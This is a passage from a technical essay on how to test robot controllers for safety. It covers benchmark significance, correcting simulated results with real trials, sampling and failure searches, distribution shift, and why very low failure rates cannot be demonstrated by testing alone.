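| 99% (5 failures) | 0.063 | 0.30 |
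| 99.4% (3 failures) | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| 100% (0 failures) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A rise to 99 percent can't be significant, a rise to 100 percent must be, and a rise to 99.4 percent may or may not be, depending on outcomes that the paper would have to publish. Jiang and colleagues used a slightly different, one-sided test that allows for differences between tasks, but they sorted results the same way.

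On LIBERO, where 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone, only 19.8 percent of the claimed improvements over the previous best were provably significant. The share was 19.7 percent on SimplerEnv, 53.3 percent on RoboCasa and 73.7 percent on RoboTwin 2.0. Some of the remaining gaps might turn out to be significant if the papers included the outcome of each episode, so the other four-fifths of the LIBERO gains aren't necessarily noise. Jiang and colleagues point out that RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so their scores lie further apart, and larger gaps are easier to prove significant. A safety evaluation can avoid this uncertainty by publishing one row per pair, with the condition and both outcomes.

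A significant gain may also reflect a narrower ability than readers assume. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that can't read instructions and looks up each task by number. It came within one percentage point of the best published score on three of LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

### Differences that change with the conditions

The controller that performs better under one set of conditions may not perform better under another. Abuelsamen cites Bench2Dex, a benchmark for two-handed robots, where the best controller under familiar conditions succeeded in about half its trials. When several conditions changed at once, it succeeded in a fifth, and a different controller did best.

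Even modest changes to the test conditions can shrink one controller's lead over another. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a robot arm receives chains of five instructions, and its score is the average number it completes per chain. The standard test always places the blocks in the same positions, although they varied during training. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range, the score of a controller called X-VLA fell from 4.17 to 3.14. The older RoboFlamingo lost only 0.50, so about half an instruction of X-VLA's lead depended on the fixed positions.

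The benefit of the humanoid's filter varied in the same way. It made no difference among familiar obstacles, but lowered the collision rate by 20 percentage points among the ladders and 40 among the tubes. Its average benefit in a building therefore depends on how common each kind of obstacle is there. If ladders and hanging tubes each appeared on 1 crossing in 100 and the filter made no difference on the rest, the filter would prevent a collision on 0.6 percent of crossings. An evaluator sampling crossings at random from that building would need about 1,300 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of seeing at least six pairs with different outcomes.

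## Saving hardware tests with simulation and targeted search

Detecting the benefit of the humanoid's filter in an ordinary building would take about 1,300 matched pairs of crossings, and few research groups could supervise that many on hardware. They are easy to run in simulation because nobody has to set up physical obstacles, and Abuelsamen describes simulators that run thousands of environments in parallel. An evaluator can also simulate the linen cart moving towards a running child, then repeat the same encounter with a different controller.

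Simulation alone can't supply a real failure rate, though. If the simulated cart makes 3,000 trips without a collision, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on only the simulated cart's failure rate. The real cart's rate could be much higher if the simulator leaves out whatever causes its collisions. For robot hands, the main weakness is contact physics. Abuelsamen cites a study concluding that every existing method of simulating contact gives up some accuracy, robustness or efficiency. For a robot that should touch nothing, the simulated sensors probably matter more. If a simulated laser scanner returned a clean point from every surface, the simulated robot would avoid thin tubes and glass doors as easily as boxes.

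### Six successes in simulation, 47 on the real arm

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) tested six robot-arm controllers on four tasks, both on a real arm and in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic copies of the same scenes. Each controller ran 50 times per task in each setting. The table shows some of the largest disagreements between the two, along with two closer results.

| Controller and task | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
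|---|---|---|
| Open π0, eggplant into sink | 6 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Open π0, eggplant into basket | 45 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| OpenVLA, close drawer | 2 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| SuSIE, close drawer | 41 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| OpenVLA, open drawer | 32 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| MiniVLA, open drawer | 30 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The simulator overestimates some success rates and underestimates others, so a fixed correction would not work. Averages can also hide these errors. Over the four tasks, Open π0 succeeded in 54.5 percent of simulated runs and 61.5 percent of real ones, but on the sink task the simulated and real success rates differed by 82 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some controllers more than others. If so, a simulator that is accurate for one controller may be inaccurate for another.

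### Correcting a simulation with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. The evaluator draws conditions at random from the target population, builds a digital copy of each, and runs the controller in all the copies. The evaluator then picks some of those conditions at random and runs the real robot in them too, which gives a real score and a simulated score for the same condition. The estimate of the real average is

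average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

In one experiment, researchers trained a controller on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each run scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. On 60 objects tested both ways, the average score was 0.246 on the real arm and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulated score was 0.058 too low. On 700 additional simulated objects, the average was 0.174, and adding the 0.058 correction gives 0.232. This corrected estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly biased, provided that the simulator's average error is the same on the 60 objects as on the additional 700.

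The interval has to allow for chance in both the simulated average and the correction. Badithela and colleagues compute it with a betting method like the sequential test in the previous section. They discard any candidate value for the true average if a gambler betting against it wins too much. More simulation reduces only the uncertainty in the simulated average, so the interval eventually stops shrinking unless someone also runs more pairs to reduce the uncertainty in the correction. Here the 90 percent interval was 0.187 wide with the real trials alone and 0.16 wide with 700 simulations added. The researchers estimate that this saves over 25 percent of hardware trials.

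The saving depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones, condition by condition. Let σ_R and σ_S be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S.

Combining the two kinds of trial helps only if this is smaller than σ_R², the variance of the real scores alone, which requires

ρ > σ_S / (2σ_R).

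If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation must therefore exceed 0.5. Badithela and colleagues report three cases, two of them with a version of π0 that they had trained to put objects in a box:

| Controller | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
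| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

With very large samples and unlimited simulation, the variances in the first row would allow about half the hardware tests to be saved. The actual saving is smaller, partly because an interval guaranteed to hold for small samples has to be wider. The correlation in that row also relies on averaging over repeated runs, which removes much of the luck in single runs. Each of the 60 real scores averages five runs from different starting positions, and each simulated score averages 100 runs.

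An evaluator could try to avoid the threshold by shrinking the simulated scores before subtracting them. The best shrinkage factor would reduce the variance to (1 − ρ²)σ_R², but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tried an existing method of this type on artificial data with a known average, and its intervals missed that average too often as the amount of simulated data grew.

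The third row is the closest to a safety test. The real arm nearly always succeeded, so its scores hardly varied and the simulator had little to predict. When collisions are rare, simulation saves hardware trials only if more than about half of the simulated collisions also happen in the matching real trials. Suppose the linen cart collides on 1 percent of real trips, and the simulator reproduces all of those collisions but adds as many false ones. Using it would save no hardware trials. If neither the real nor the simulated cart collides in any pair, the pairs don't show whether the simulator can reproduce a collision.

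Two newer methods relax other requirements. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with confidence sequences, so the evaluator can stop the hardware trials at any point. *X4Val* (2026) does not need matched pairs. It trains a neural network on a few real results and many from simulation or another platform, then uses the network's predictions to narrow the interval for the real robot.

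### When the paired trials cover only familiar conditions

The method's guarantee requires the pairs of real and simulated trials to be a random sample of the conditions in the claim. If the real trials use only familiar obstacles, their agreement with the simulator doesn't justify relying on simulation for unfamiliar ones. Results from Zhou and colleagues show how badly a correction from one task can fail on another. On the task of opening a drawer, Open π0 succeeded in 24 of 50 real runs and 34 of 50 simulated ones, which gives a correction of −20 percentage points. Applying this correction to the simulated result for the sink task gives a success rate of −8 percent, when the true figure was about 94 percent.

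The correlation can change just as easily. The two π0 rows in the table differ by one starting position. The correlation was 0.59 with that position included but disappeared without it, because the arm succeeded almost every time from the other three. An evaluator who had measured the correlation on one set of starting positions would have badly misjudged how much simulation helps on the other.

Badithela and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. There is no large collection of real objects with matching digital models, so they took their additional simulated objects from a different source and removed those with no real counterpart. In simulation, π0 scored 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, so the two sets may not have been equally hard.

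For the humanoid, the pairs would have to include ladders, hanging tubes and anything else the claim covers, each built in a real room. Simulation can reduce the number of real arrangements but can't replace them entirely. If a saving of a quarter applied to Abuelsamen's proposed test of about 93 unseen objects, the evaluator would still need about 70.

### Testing hard conditions more often than they occur

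Another way to save trials is to concentrate them where failures are likely and correct for this afterwards. Suppose thin hanging objects make up 2 percent of the obstacles the linen cart meets. The evaluator gives them half of the 100 tests, and the cart hits 6 of the 50. It hits none of 50 ordinary obstacles. Weighting each group by its share of deployment gives an overall failure rate of

0.02 × 6/50 + 0.98 × 0/50 = 0.24 percent.

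This is stratified sampling with trial numbers deliberately out of proportion to how often each condition occurs in deployment. Importance sampling applies the same idea by weighting individual trials, which is useful when conditions vary continuously, as obstacle width does. Each trial's weight is the frequency of its condition in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. In the example, a trial with a hanging object has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and one with an ordinary obstacle has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Adding the weights of the six failures and dividing by the 100 trials gives the same failure rate as before, 0.24 percent.

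Each ordinary trial carries so much weight that hitting a single ordinary obstacle would have raised the estimate from 0.24 to 2.2 percent. The cart hit nothing in its 50 ordinary trials, but that only puts an upper bound of 5.8 percent on its failure rate with ordinary obstacles, which make up nearly all of deployment. Combining cautious bounds for the two groups, each at 97.5 percent confidence, limits the overall failure rate only to about 7.5 percent. Testing 100 obstacles drawn at random from deployment would give a bound of 3 percent if the cart hit none of them, which has a 79 percent chance of happening if the true rate is 0.24 percent. Oversampling hard cases shows how the cart copes with hanging objects, but it doesn't establish that the cart is safe around ordinary ones.

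To estimate the overall rate most precisely, an evaluator should make each group's share of the trials proportional to *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *w* is the group's share of deployment and *p* is its failure rate. If the cart hits 12 percent of hanging objects and 1 in 1,000 ordinary obstacles, hanging objects should get about 17 percent of the trials. They should get half only if the cart hits about 1 in 23,000 ordinary obstacles. An evaluator who doesn't know the failure rate for ordinary obstacles should therefore be careful about moving trials away from them.

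The weights also need evidence. If a survey recorded one hanging object in 50 encounters, the best estimate of their share would be 2 percent, but the true share could be from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. At a 12 percent collision rate, hanging objects would add between 0.006 and 1.3 percentage points to the cart's failure rate.

Weighting is most valuable in simulation, where the evaluator controls how often each condition appears. If all the simulated cart's collisions come from hanging objects, seeing six collisions takes about 2,500 random encounters but only about 50 encounters with hanging objects. Badithela and colleagues cite a 2018 study by O'Kelly and others that used importance sampling in simulation to assess the safety of a self-driving controller. They add that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias the guarantee.

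### Searching for failures

Weighting works only if the evaluator knows the probability of choosing each condition. In a search, the evaluator doesn't know these probabilities, because they use how close the robot came to failing in one condition to pick a worse one. If 40 of the last 100 runs ended in a collision, the search was working well, but 40 percent is not an estimate of the robot's collision rate.

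Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, automates such a search in simulation. A learning program controls the disturbances around the robot, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The program receives a reward if the robot collides and a penalty for each improbable disturbance. If the robot doesn't collide, the program receives a further penalty that grows with the robot's distance from a collision. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions with the least improbable disturbances it can find. The evaluator learns how probable one route to a collision is under the assumed disturbances, but the failure rate is the total probability of all routes, including any the search missed.

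A search in simulation can also point to the wrong weakness. A search for Open π0's worst task in SIMPLER would have picked the sink, where the real arm succeeded 47 times out of 50, and missed the basket, where it succeeded seven times. Each failure found in simulation needs at least one real trial to confirm it, and the conditions that passed in simulation need some real trials too.

An unsuccessful search shows only that a particular method, with a particular budget, found no failure among the conditions it could produce. Even within that range, the search may have stayed in the wrong area because the robot's distance from a collision did not indicate where the collisions were.

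An evaluator can make the search result more informative by planting known faults in the controller, such as blindness to objects below a certain width, and counting how many the search finds. If the search misses half of the planted faults, its failure to find others is a poor reason to trust the robot. If it finds all of 20 planted faults, the zero-failure formula puts its miss rate below 13.9 percent for faults of that kind. This is only weak evidence about how well it finds faults that nobody thought to plant.

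### Predicting failures from edited images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to find a robot's weaknesses without running it in the new conditions. They take photographs from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary trials and edit them with an image generator, for example by adding a rubbish bin or turning the light blue. A vision-language model discards edits that don't match the request.

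The controller's neural network then turns each edited image into a list of numbers. The method measures how far that list is from those of ordinary training images and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matched the controller's known failure rate, about 35 percent. The predicted failure rate for a new condition is the share of its edited images that are flagged.

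They tested the predictions for two controllers on a real arm, with at least 20 runs per controller in each of 12 changed conditions, for more than 500 runs in all. The rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8 for the first controller and 0.7 for the second, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. With 20 runs per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of about nine points when the success rate is near 50 percent. So the first controller's predictions were about as accurate as the experiment could measure, and the second's were probably less accurate.

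Some of the weaknesses were hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut a controller's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method correctly ranked the height change as much more harmful. The researchers collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions it predicted would be worst, and success rates in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

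These predictions are good for deciding where to send the robot first, but an error of ten points is far too large to support a claim that a cart collides on fewer than 1 percent of trips. The method also misses any change the camera can't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It wouldn't have explained the humanoid's collisions with hanging tubes if the laser scanner caused them.

### Choosing the next trial

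When trials have to take place on hardware, a statistical model can help choose them. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how well each controller will perform on each task, based on the combinations already tested. The model uses the wording of the tasks to judge which are similar, since a robot that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange.

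The procedure starts with three runs of every controller on one random task. It then repeatedly picks the cell expected to be most informative, runs three trials there and retrains the model. To measure how informative a cell is, it draws ten predictions from randomly altered versions of the model and checks how much they disagree. One choice in ten is random, in case the model is confidently wrong. Because changing tasks takes work, the score for each cell is

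expected information / (1 + λ × cost of switching),

where λ sets how much the cost matters. If λ times the cost is 3, a new task has to promise four times as much information as another run on the current one. That makes sense for filling in a fixed table cheaply. For a safety claim about new conditions, the same penalty could keep the robot too long at one obstacle, so the evaluator should set a minimum number of conditions beforehand.

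*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* measures the saving for a single controller. The researchers replayed results from their full grid of 2,331 real trials over three tasks, with a limit of 100 trials per task and the first 30 chosen at random. Active selection typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The replay used one recorded result per combination and assumed that repeating a run would give the same outcome.

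The savings come from assuming that similar conditions give similar results. In this experiment that was mostly true, and the effect of changing two factors together was roughly the sum of their separate effects, unlike in the larger simulated study by Fei and colleagues. A narrow weakness, such as one range of tube widths that the scanner misses, could lie between the tested points without affecting the model's predictions. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to actively chosen trials, because they aren't random draws. An evaluator who wants a bound that doesn't depend on the model needs a separate random sample.

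### Near misses

Clearances can also help estimate a collision rate. If close passes follow a regular pattern, an evaluator can extend it to estimate how often the gap would shrink to zero. Suppose the linen cart makes 100 trips without a collision, passing within 20 cm of an obstacle on 20 trips, within 15 cm on 10 and within 10 cm on 5. The number halves with every 5 cm, so extending the pattern gives 2.5 trips within 5 cm and 1.25 with no gap, a collision rate of about 1.25 percent. With the same 100 trips, the zero-failure formula would only put the rate below 3 percent.

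Even if the pattern is real, small chance differences in the counts can change the estimate a lot. The same cart could by chance have produced counts of 20, 7 and 2, which fall by a factor of about three at each step. Extrapolating from those counts gives a collision rate of about 0.25 percent, a fifth of the first estimate.

A more serious problem is the assumption that collisions have the same causes as near misses and are only more extreme. That may be reasonable for a cart that detects a trolley and sometimes turns a little late. It fails for objects the cart doesn't detect, such as a clear glass door, because the cart doesn't turn at all. If such a door caused a collision on 1 trip in 100, the clearances on the other 99 trips could contain no sign of it. This is most likely in unseen conditions, since the sensor may completely fail to detect a new material or shape.

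A safety filter can cause the opposite error. The humanoid's filter lets *h* shrink by at most about half each second, so for a stationary obstacle that the scanner detects, *h* should approach zero without reaching it. The robot could then pass close to many walls with little risk of touching them, and extrapolating from these near passes would overstate its collision rate.

Before extrapolating, an evaluator should check whether the sensors had detected the object in each earlier collision. If they had in nearly every case, clearance may be a useful guide for similar obstacles. The evaluator should count collisions with undetected objects separately.

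### Real robots that run their own tests

AutoEval is mainly a system for testing real arms with little human help. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 example images, classifies each run as a success or failure, and a second controller puts the objects back. In one 24-hour period, a station ran about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer and needed a person three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that automation cuts human time by more than 99 percent. AutoEval's results had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from tests run by people, far higher than the simulator's.

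Most of those trials are repeats. The position of the drawer varies a little, but the lighting is constant, and AutoEval doesn't support deliberate changes to lighting, camera angle or surrounding objects. If the within-condition correlation is 0.3, 850 trials with one drawer provide roughly as much evidence about drawers in general as three independent trials.

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) adds more variety by never resetting the scene. A vision-language model looks at the objects wherever the last run left them, generates a feasible task and writes yes-or-no questions for grading. A second model answers the questions from video. The researchers collected more than 3,000 runs on two kinds of robot, at 23 runs an hour per station compared with 14.8 for manual testing. Each 100 runs took five minutes of human work instead of four hours. For five controllers, the scores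 had a 0.94 correlation with average progress in a separate manual test.

This does add new arrangements and tasks, but the tasks involved only 32 objects, and the researchers describe only four set-ups. If a controller's 350 runs were spread evenly over four set-ups, and the within-condition correlation was 0.1, they would give about as much evidence about new set-ups as 36 independent trials. Neighbouring runs may be more strongly correlated than that, because each run starts from the last one's result. Sandhu and colleagues present the method as a complement to controlled tests of new conditions, not a replacement.

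Both systems also leave out some events a safety test should count. ScaleEvals checks each task for safety before running it. AutoEval repeats any trial in which a motor fails, often after the arm has hit something hard, and reports only the repeat. Reporting only the repeat makes sense when measuring how often an arm closes a drawer, but a collision count would have to include the original. Automatic grading is another weakness. The ScaleEvals grader agreed with people on 90.7 percent of questions, and its errors were mostly false reports of success when depth, hidden objects or contact were hard to judge from the video. A grader with that error rate couldn't measure a 1 percent collision rate, so a safety test would need contact sensors or a person checking the recordings.

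Automation makes trials easy to repeat, so most of the remaining human work is in setting up new conditions. Zhou and colleagues hope that other institutions will build stations, each of which would add at least one new condition. They estimate one to three hours of human work per station, so 20 stations would take 20 to 60 hours. In a cautious bound on failures in new conditions, the 20 stations would count as 20 samples, however many trials each one ran.

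## When deployment differs from the test or the tolerable rate is very low

Every upper bound so far applies to the population from which the evaluator drew the test conditions, but the conditions a robot meets in deployment don't always come from that population. Suppose the linen cart's evaluator drew trips from a summer survey, and in December the hospital hangs decorations and extra cables across its corridors. The cart may avoid any given obstacle as well as before, but it now meets the difficult ones more often. An evaluator who knows the new frequencies can reweight the old results, as with a stratified sample, and one who knows only how much the frequencies might change can still correct the bound.

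### Correcting a bound for changed frequencies

Let condition *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of the test population and a share *d*ᵢ of deployment, and let *f*ᵢ be the robot's failure rate in it. The test gives an upper bound *U* on the sum of all the *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, but the hospital needs a bound on the sum of the *d*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. The difference between the two sums is

(*d*₁ − *q*₁)*f*₁ + (*d*₂ − *q*₂)*f*₂ + …

At worst, the robot always fails in the conditions that have become more common and never fails in those that have become rarer. The deployment failure rate then exceeds the test failure rate by the total of all the increases in share, which statisticians call the total variation distance, *D*. The deployment failure rate is therefore at most *U* + *D*. If *U* is 1 percent and *D* is 10 percent, the corrected bound is 11 percent.

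The other correction uses *R*, the largest ratio of a condition's deployment share to its test share. Since *d*ᵢ is at most *R* times *q*ᵢ, the deployment failure rate is at most *R* times *U*. If *U* is 1 percent and *R* is 5, the corrected bound is 5 percent.

Both examples can describe the same hospital. Suppose hanging objects made up 2.5 percent of the test population and make up 12.5 percent of deployment, with everything else proportionally rarer. The distance is then 0.1 and the largest ratio is 5. The ratio bound is tighter here, and it is exact in the worst case. A cart that hit 40 percent of hanging objects and nothing else would fail 1 percent of the time in the test and 5 percent of the time in deployment. The 40 percent rate is plausible, because the unfiltered humanoid hit the hanging tubes at that rate.

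The ratio bound gives no limit if deployment contains a kind of obstacle that was absent from the test, because that kind's test share is zero and the ratio is infinite. Adding the distance still works, because a new kind of obstacle can raise the failure rate by no more than its share of encounters. An evaluator can also combine the two corrections by multiplying *U* by the largest ratio among the tested kinds and then adding the share of untested kinds, which the missing mass estimates. If *U* is 1 percent, the largest ratio is 2 and untested kinds make up 1 percent of encounters, the bound is 3 percent.

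These corrections can make a test much longer. To claim a failure rate under 1 percent in deployment with a ratio of 5, the evaluator needs a test bound of 0.2 percent, which takes 1,497 trials without a failure instead of 299. If the evaluator knows only that the distance may be 0.1, no number of trials is enough, because the correction alone is 10 percentage points.

Both corrections assume that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If the hospital replaces its drip stands with thinner ones, the share of encounters with drip stands doesn't change, but the cart may hit them more often. The evaluator could treat thin drip stands as a separate condition, but the test never included that condition.

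### Bounds from an inaccurate simulator

A simulator can be wrong about the failure rate in every condition, so correcting for how often each condition occurs isn't enough. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, measure the shift in the robot's results instead of its surroundings. When counting failures, the evaluator assumes that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and adds α to the simulated bound. α can be much smaller than the total variation distance because changes that don't affect the robot's performance don't add to it, but the evaluator can't calculate it from the frequencies of the conditions.

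The method also covers graded results, such as a cost that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle. Here α is the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the share of runs below any given cost (the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). If an evaluator sets α at 0.03 and wants a cost limit that 95 percent of real runs will stay within, the evaluator computes a limit for 98 percent of simulated runs, which takes at least 149 runs instead of 59.

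Vincent and colleagues checked the method on a simulated walking robot by changing how much its starting position varied. They tried allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and the bounds held with their stated confidence whenever the true shift was within the allowance. This confirms the mathematics, but the test used a second simulation in place of the real world. They acknowledge that choosing the allowance, α, for a real problem may be difficult. One controller in the AutoEval comparison by Zhou and colleagues failed far more often on the real arm than in simulation. Covering that gap would have required an α of about 0.76, which nobody would have chosen without running the real arm.

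### Detecting a shift from the robot's results

Evaluators can also watch for a shift after deployment. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a controller in a way that yields an upper bound on its average cost under the training conditions, with 99 percent confidence. The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a failed grasp. If the average cost over *n* new runs exceeds the bound by τ, the probability of a result that bad under the training conditions is at most

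exp(−2*n*τ²).

When this falls below 5 percent, the method classifies the new conditions as out-of-distribution. The researchers use that term only for changes that make the robot perform worse, a narrower meaning than usual.

In one experiment, a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs was guaranteed to fail at most 10 percent of the time. When the researchers gave the real arm bowls instead, their detection method detected the change after three attempts. When they spread mugs over progressively larger areas, it raised an alarm only at the widest range, 0.5 m.

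The other experiment used a small drone that chose its route from depth images. The researchers flew it ten times in each of several settings and detected a shift when the wind was strongest, at about 5 m/s. The wind didn't appear in the depth images, so a method that examined only the controller's output would have missed it. Such methods can also raise needless alarms. When a simulated change left the drone's performance almost the same, two of them flagged 100 and 98.6 percent of the test sets, while the new method flagged 0.1 percent.

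The method raised no alarm when the drone flew among obstacles with narrower gaps, because ten flights gave only 81 percent confidence that performance had worsened. The lack of an alarm doesn't show that the drone was as safe there as in training. With ten runs, the average cost has to exceed the bound by 0.39 to trigger an alarm, so a cart guaranteed to collide in at most 1 percent of runs would have to collide in four of the ten to trigger one. An exact binomial test would need only two collisions. But even if the cart's true collision rate had risen from 1 to 5 percent, ten runs would include two or more collisions only 9 percent of the time.

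The method therefore works well for large drops in performance, but it can raise an alarm only after the robot has failed. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting the costs in advance as future work. Such predictions would matter most for failures that must be very rare.

### One failure in a million hours

A failure rate of 1 percent is much too high for serious injuries, and even a tiny rate can be too high for a large fleet. Morgan Stanley researchers project a billion humanoids by 2050, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in July 2026. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and injured someone once every million hours, they would injure two million people a year.

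*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a stricter limit for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a given critical system.

The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as trials. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *t* ≈ 3/λ. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in a million hours, an evaluator must observe about 3 million hours without a failure.

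| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last column assumes that the robots' hours are independent, which 1,000 robots in one warehouse would not provide.

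Kalra and Paddock made the same argument about cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common. But a low rate of minor crashes supports a claim about deaths only if the two kinds of crash have similar causes. Extrapolating from near misses requires the same assumption.

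Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. They allow one exception, a program that receives one input a month and can process each in a tenth of a second, which would need only 16 days of testing. A humanoid's navigation controller doesn't fit this exception because it issues five commands a second and each one changes what the robot senses next. A simulator could run it faster, but the evaluator would then have to justify a value of α smaller than one in a million.

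### Repairing faults and carrying on

Butler and Finelli estimated what it would take to reach such rates by fixing each failure as it is found. They extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight-software target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

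Repairs give smaller and smaller gains because the most frequent faults usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures became 3.6 times as long while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so developers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired version.

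A record without failures is also a weak basis for predicting a much longer period. Littlewood and Strigini take an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for *t* hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 percent, and the chance of another million is 0.1 percent. An observer can be confident of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they were almost as confident before it.

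### The hourly rates in ISO 13849

Machine builders nonetheless claim very low hourly failure rates. ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels, a to e. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e means fewer than one per ten million.

These rates apply to safety functions, such as cutting power to the motors when someone opens a gate. An engineer calculates each rate from the failure rates of the function's sensors, switches and processors, and how they connect. Manufacturers can estimate the rate for a switch because they sell many copies and switches wear out in similar ways. Littlewood and Strigini say that such calculations have given good results for mechanical and electronic systems. They also warn that the calculations rely on a correct model of the design, so they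 can miss design faults.

This method can't give a failure rate for a learned controller, because the controller's network has no parts that wear out at a known rate, and it can steer the robot into a hanging tube while every component works. If the humanoid had a level d emergency stop, the buyer would know how rarely the stop fails to cut the power, but not how often the robot would need to be stopped.

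IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the standard's most demanding level, but includes the caveat that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What the humanoid's filter guarantees

If testing the whole robot can't establish a very low rate, an argument about how part of it works may help. The humanoid's safety filter keeps *h* from shrinking faster than 0.75 *h* per second. If *h* starts at a positive value *h*₀, then after *t* seconds it is at least

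*h*₀ e^(−0.75*t*),

which is always positive. Since *h* is zero at the edge of the occupied area, the robot never gets there. The proof requires no trials, but it applies to a mathematical model of the robot and the room, so the guarantee holds only if the model is right. An evaluator can test the model's assumptions directly.

| Assumption | How it could fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows every obstacle | The scanner misses glass or a thin tube, or the program removes a low object along with the floor | Place randomly drawn objects in front of the scanner and inspect the map |
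| The robot moves at the velocity the filter commands | The robot responds late or sways as it steps | Change the command in an empty room and track the robot's motion |
| The robot fits within the radius on the map | An arm or a carried box sticks out | Film the robot from above as it turns and carries things |
| Obstacles stay still | A person or trolley approaches | Roll a padded dummy towards the robot at several speeds |

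Compton and colleagues use a very simple motion model, which treats the robot as a point that reaches any commanded velocity instantly. At the top forward speed of 1 m/s, a robot that took 0.2 seconds to respond would travel 20 cm in that time, or four squares of the map. The evaluator could measure the longest delay and add the distance the robot would travel during it at top speed to the robot's radius.

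These tests are more informative about rare failures than walking the robot past a few obstacles. If the robot scans 300 randomly drawn objects without missing one, for example, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1 percent. Full crossings are still useful because they could reveal a problem that isn't on the list of assumptions.

The guarantee also covers only collisions with obstacles. The filter's model is flat and cannot represent a fall. In the simulated comparison by Compton and colleagues, the robot fell in 8.3 percent of the two-minute trials with a goal on another floor.

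### Speed limits, protective stops and gradual release

A lower speed reduces the harm from a collision, whatever caused it. Neura Robotics' humanoid 4NE1 weighs about 80 kg. It carries 40 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, but only 10 at 0.5 m/s. Limiting the force of its arms would similarly reduce the harm from a bad movement. Both measures rely on the assumption that contact below the limit is harmless to everyone nearby, including a frail patient.

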